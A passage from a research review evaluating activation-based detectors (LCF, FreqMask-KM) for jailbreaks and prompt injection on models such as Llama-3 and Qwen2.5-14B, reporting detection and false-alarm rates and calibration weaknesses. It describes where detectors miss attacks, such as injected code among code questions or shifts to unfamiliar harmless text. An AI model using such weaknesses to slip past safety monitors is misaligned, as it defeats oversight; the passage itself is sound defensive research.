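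To separate content from style, Min and colleagues also tested the harmful requests from the jailbreaks without any adversarial framing. On Llama-3, LCF flagged 27% of these plain requests, but at least 92% of jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. False alarm rates in the jailbreak tests ranged from 13% to 22%, so LCF seems to have reacted mostly to the framing on this model. On Qwen2.5-14B, however, it flagged 92% of the plain requests.

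In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model has to process. The prompt injection tests use matched pairs of the same text with and without the injection. This removes most differences in topic, but detection still depends on the surrounding text. LCF flagged all the malicious code placed in emails, where code is out of place. When the malicious code was placed among questions about code, LCF flagged 43% of it on Llama-3 and between 88% and 100% on the other three models.

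The threshold also depends on the reference data. Min and colleagues report that calibration on general instructions doesn't transfer to emails or questions about code. Even with matching data, false-alarm rates averaged between 12% and 22% instead of the intended 10%. They attribute this to the small sample, but part of it could be systematic. They describe scoring each calibration prompt by leaving it out and refitting only the covariance between layers, so the prompt still influences the coordinates' means and standard deviations. With 200 prompts and 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, this influence would make new clean prompts look about 1% further away than calibration prompts, a gap nearly as large as the standard deviation of the distance.

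Chen and colleagues ran the clearest test of how a detector treats unfamiliar but harmless text. They expanded the safe examples with two kinds of text absent from the reference data, HellaSwag (a test of everyday reasoning) and ordinary requests for help. FreqMask-KM's AUROC then fell to between 26.5% and 75.0%. It was below 50% on three of the six models, so the detector tended to rank safe examples as more anomalous than unsafe ones.

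Rescaling the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, corrected this and raised the AUROC to between 96.2% and 98.6%. The correction works because unsafe texts and new harmless texts tend to fall into different clusters, but it needs labelled examples of both.
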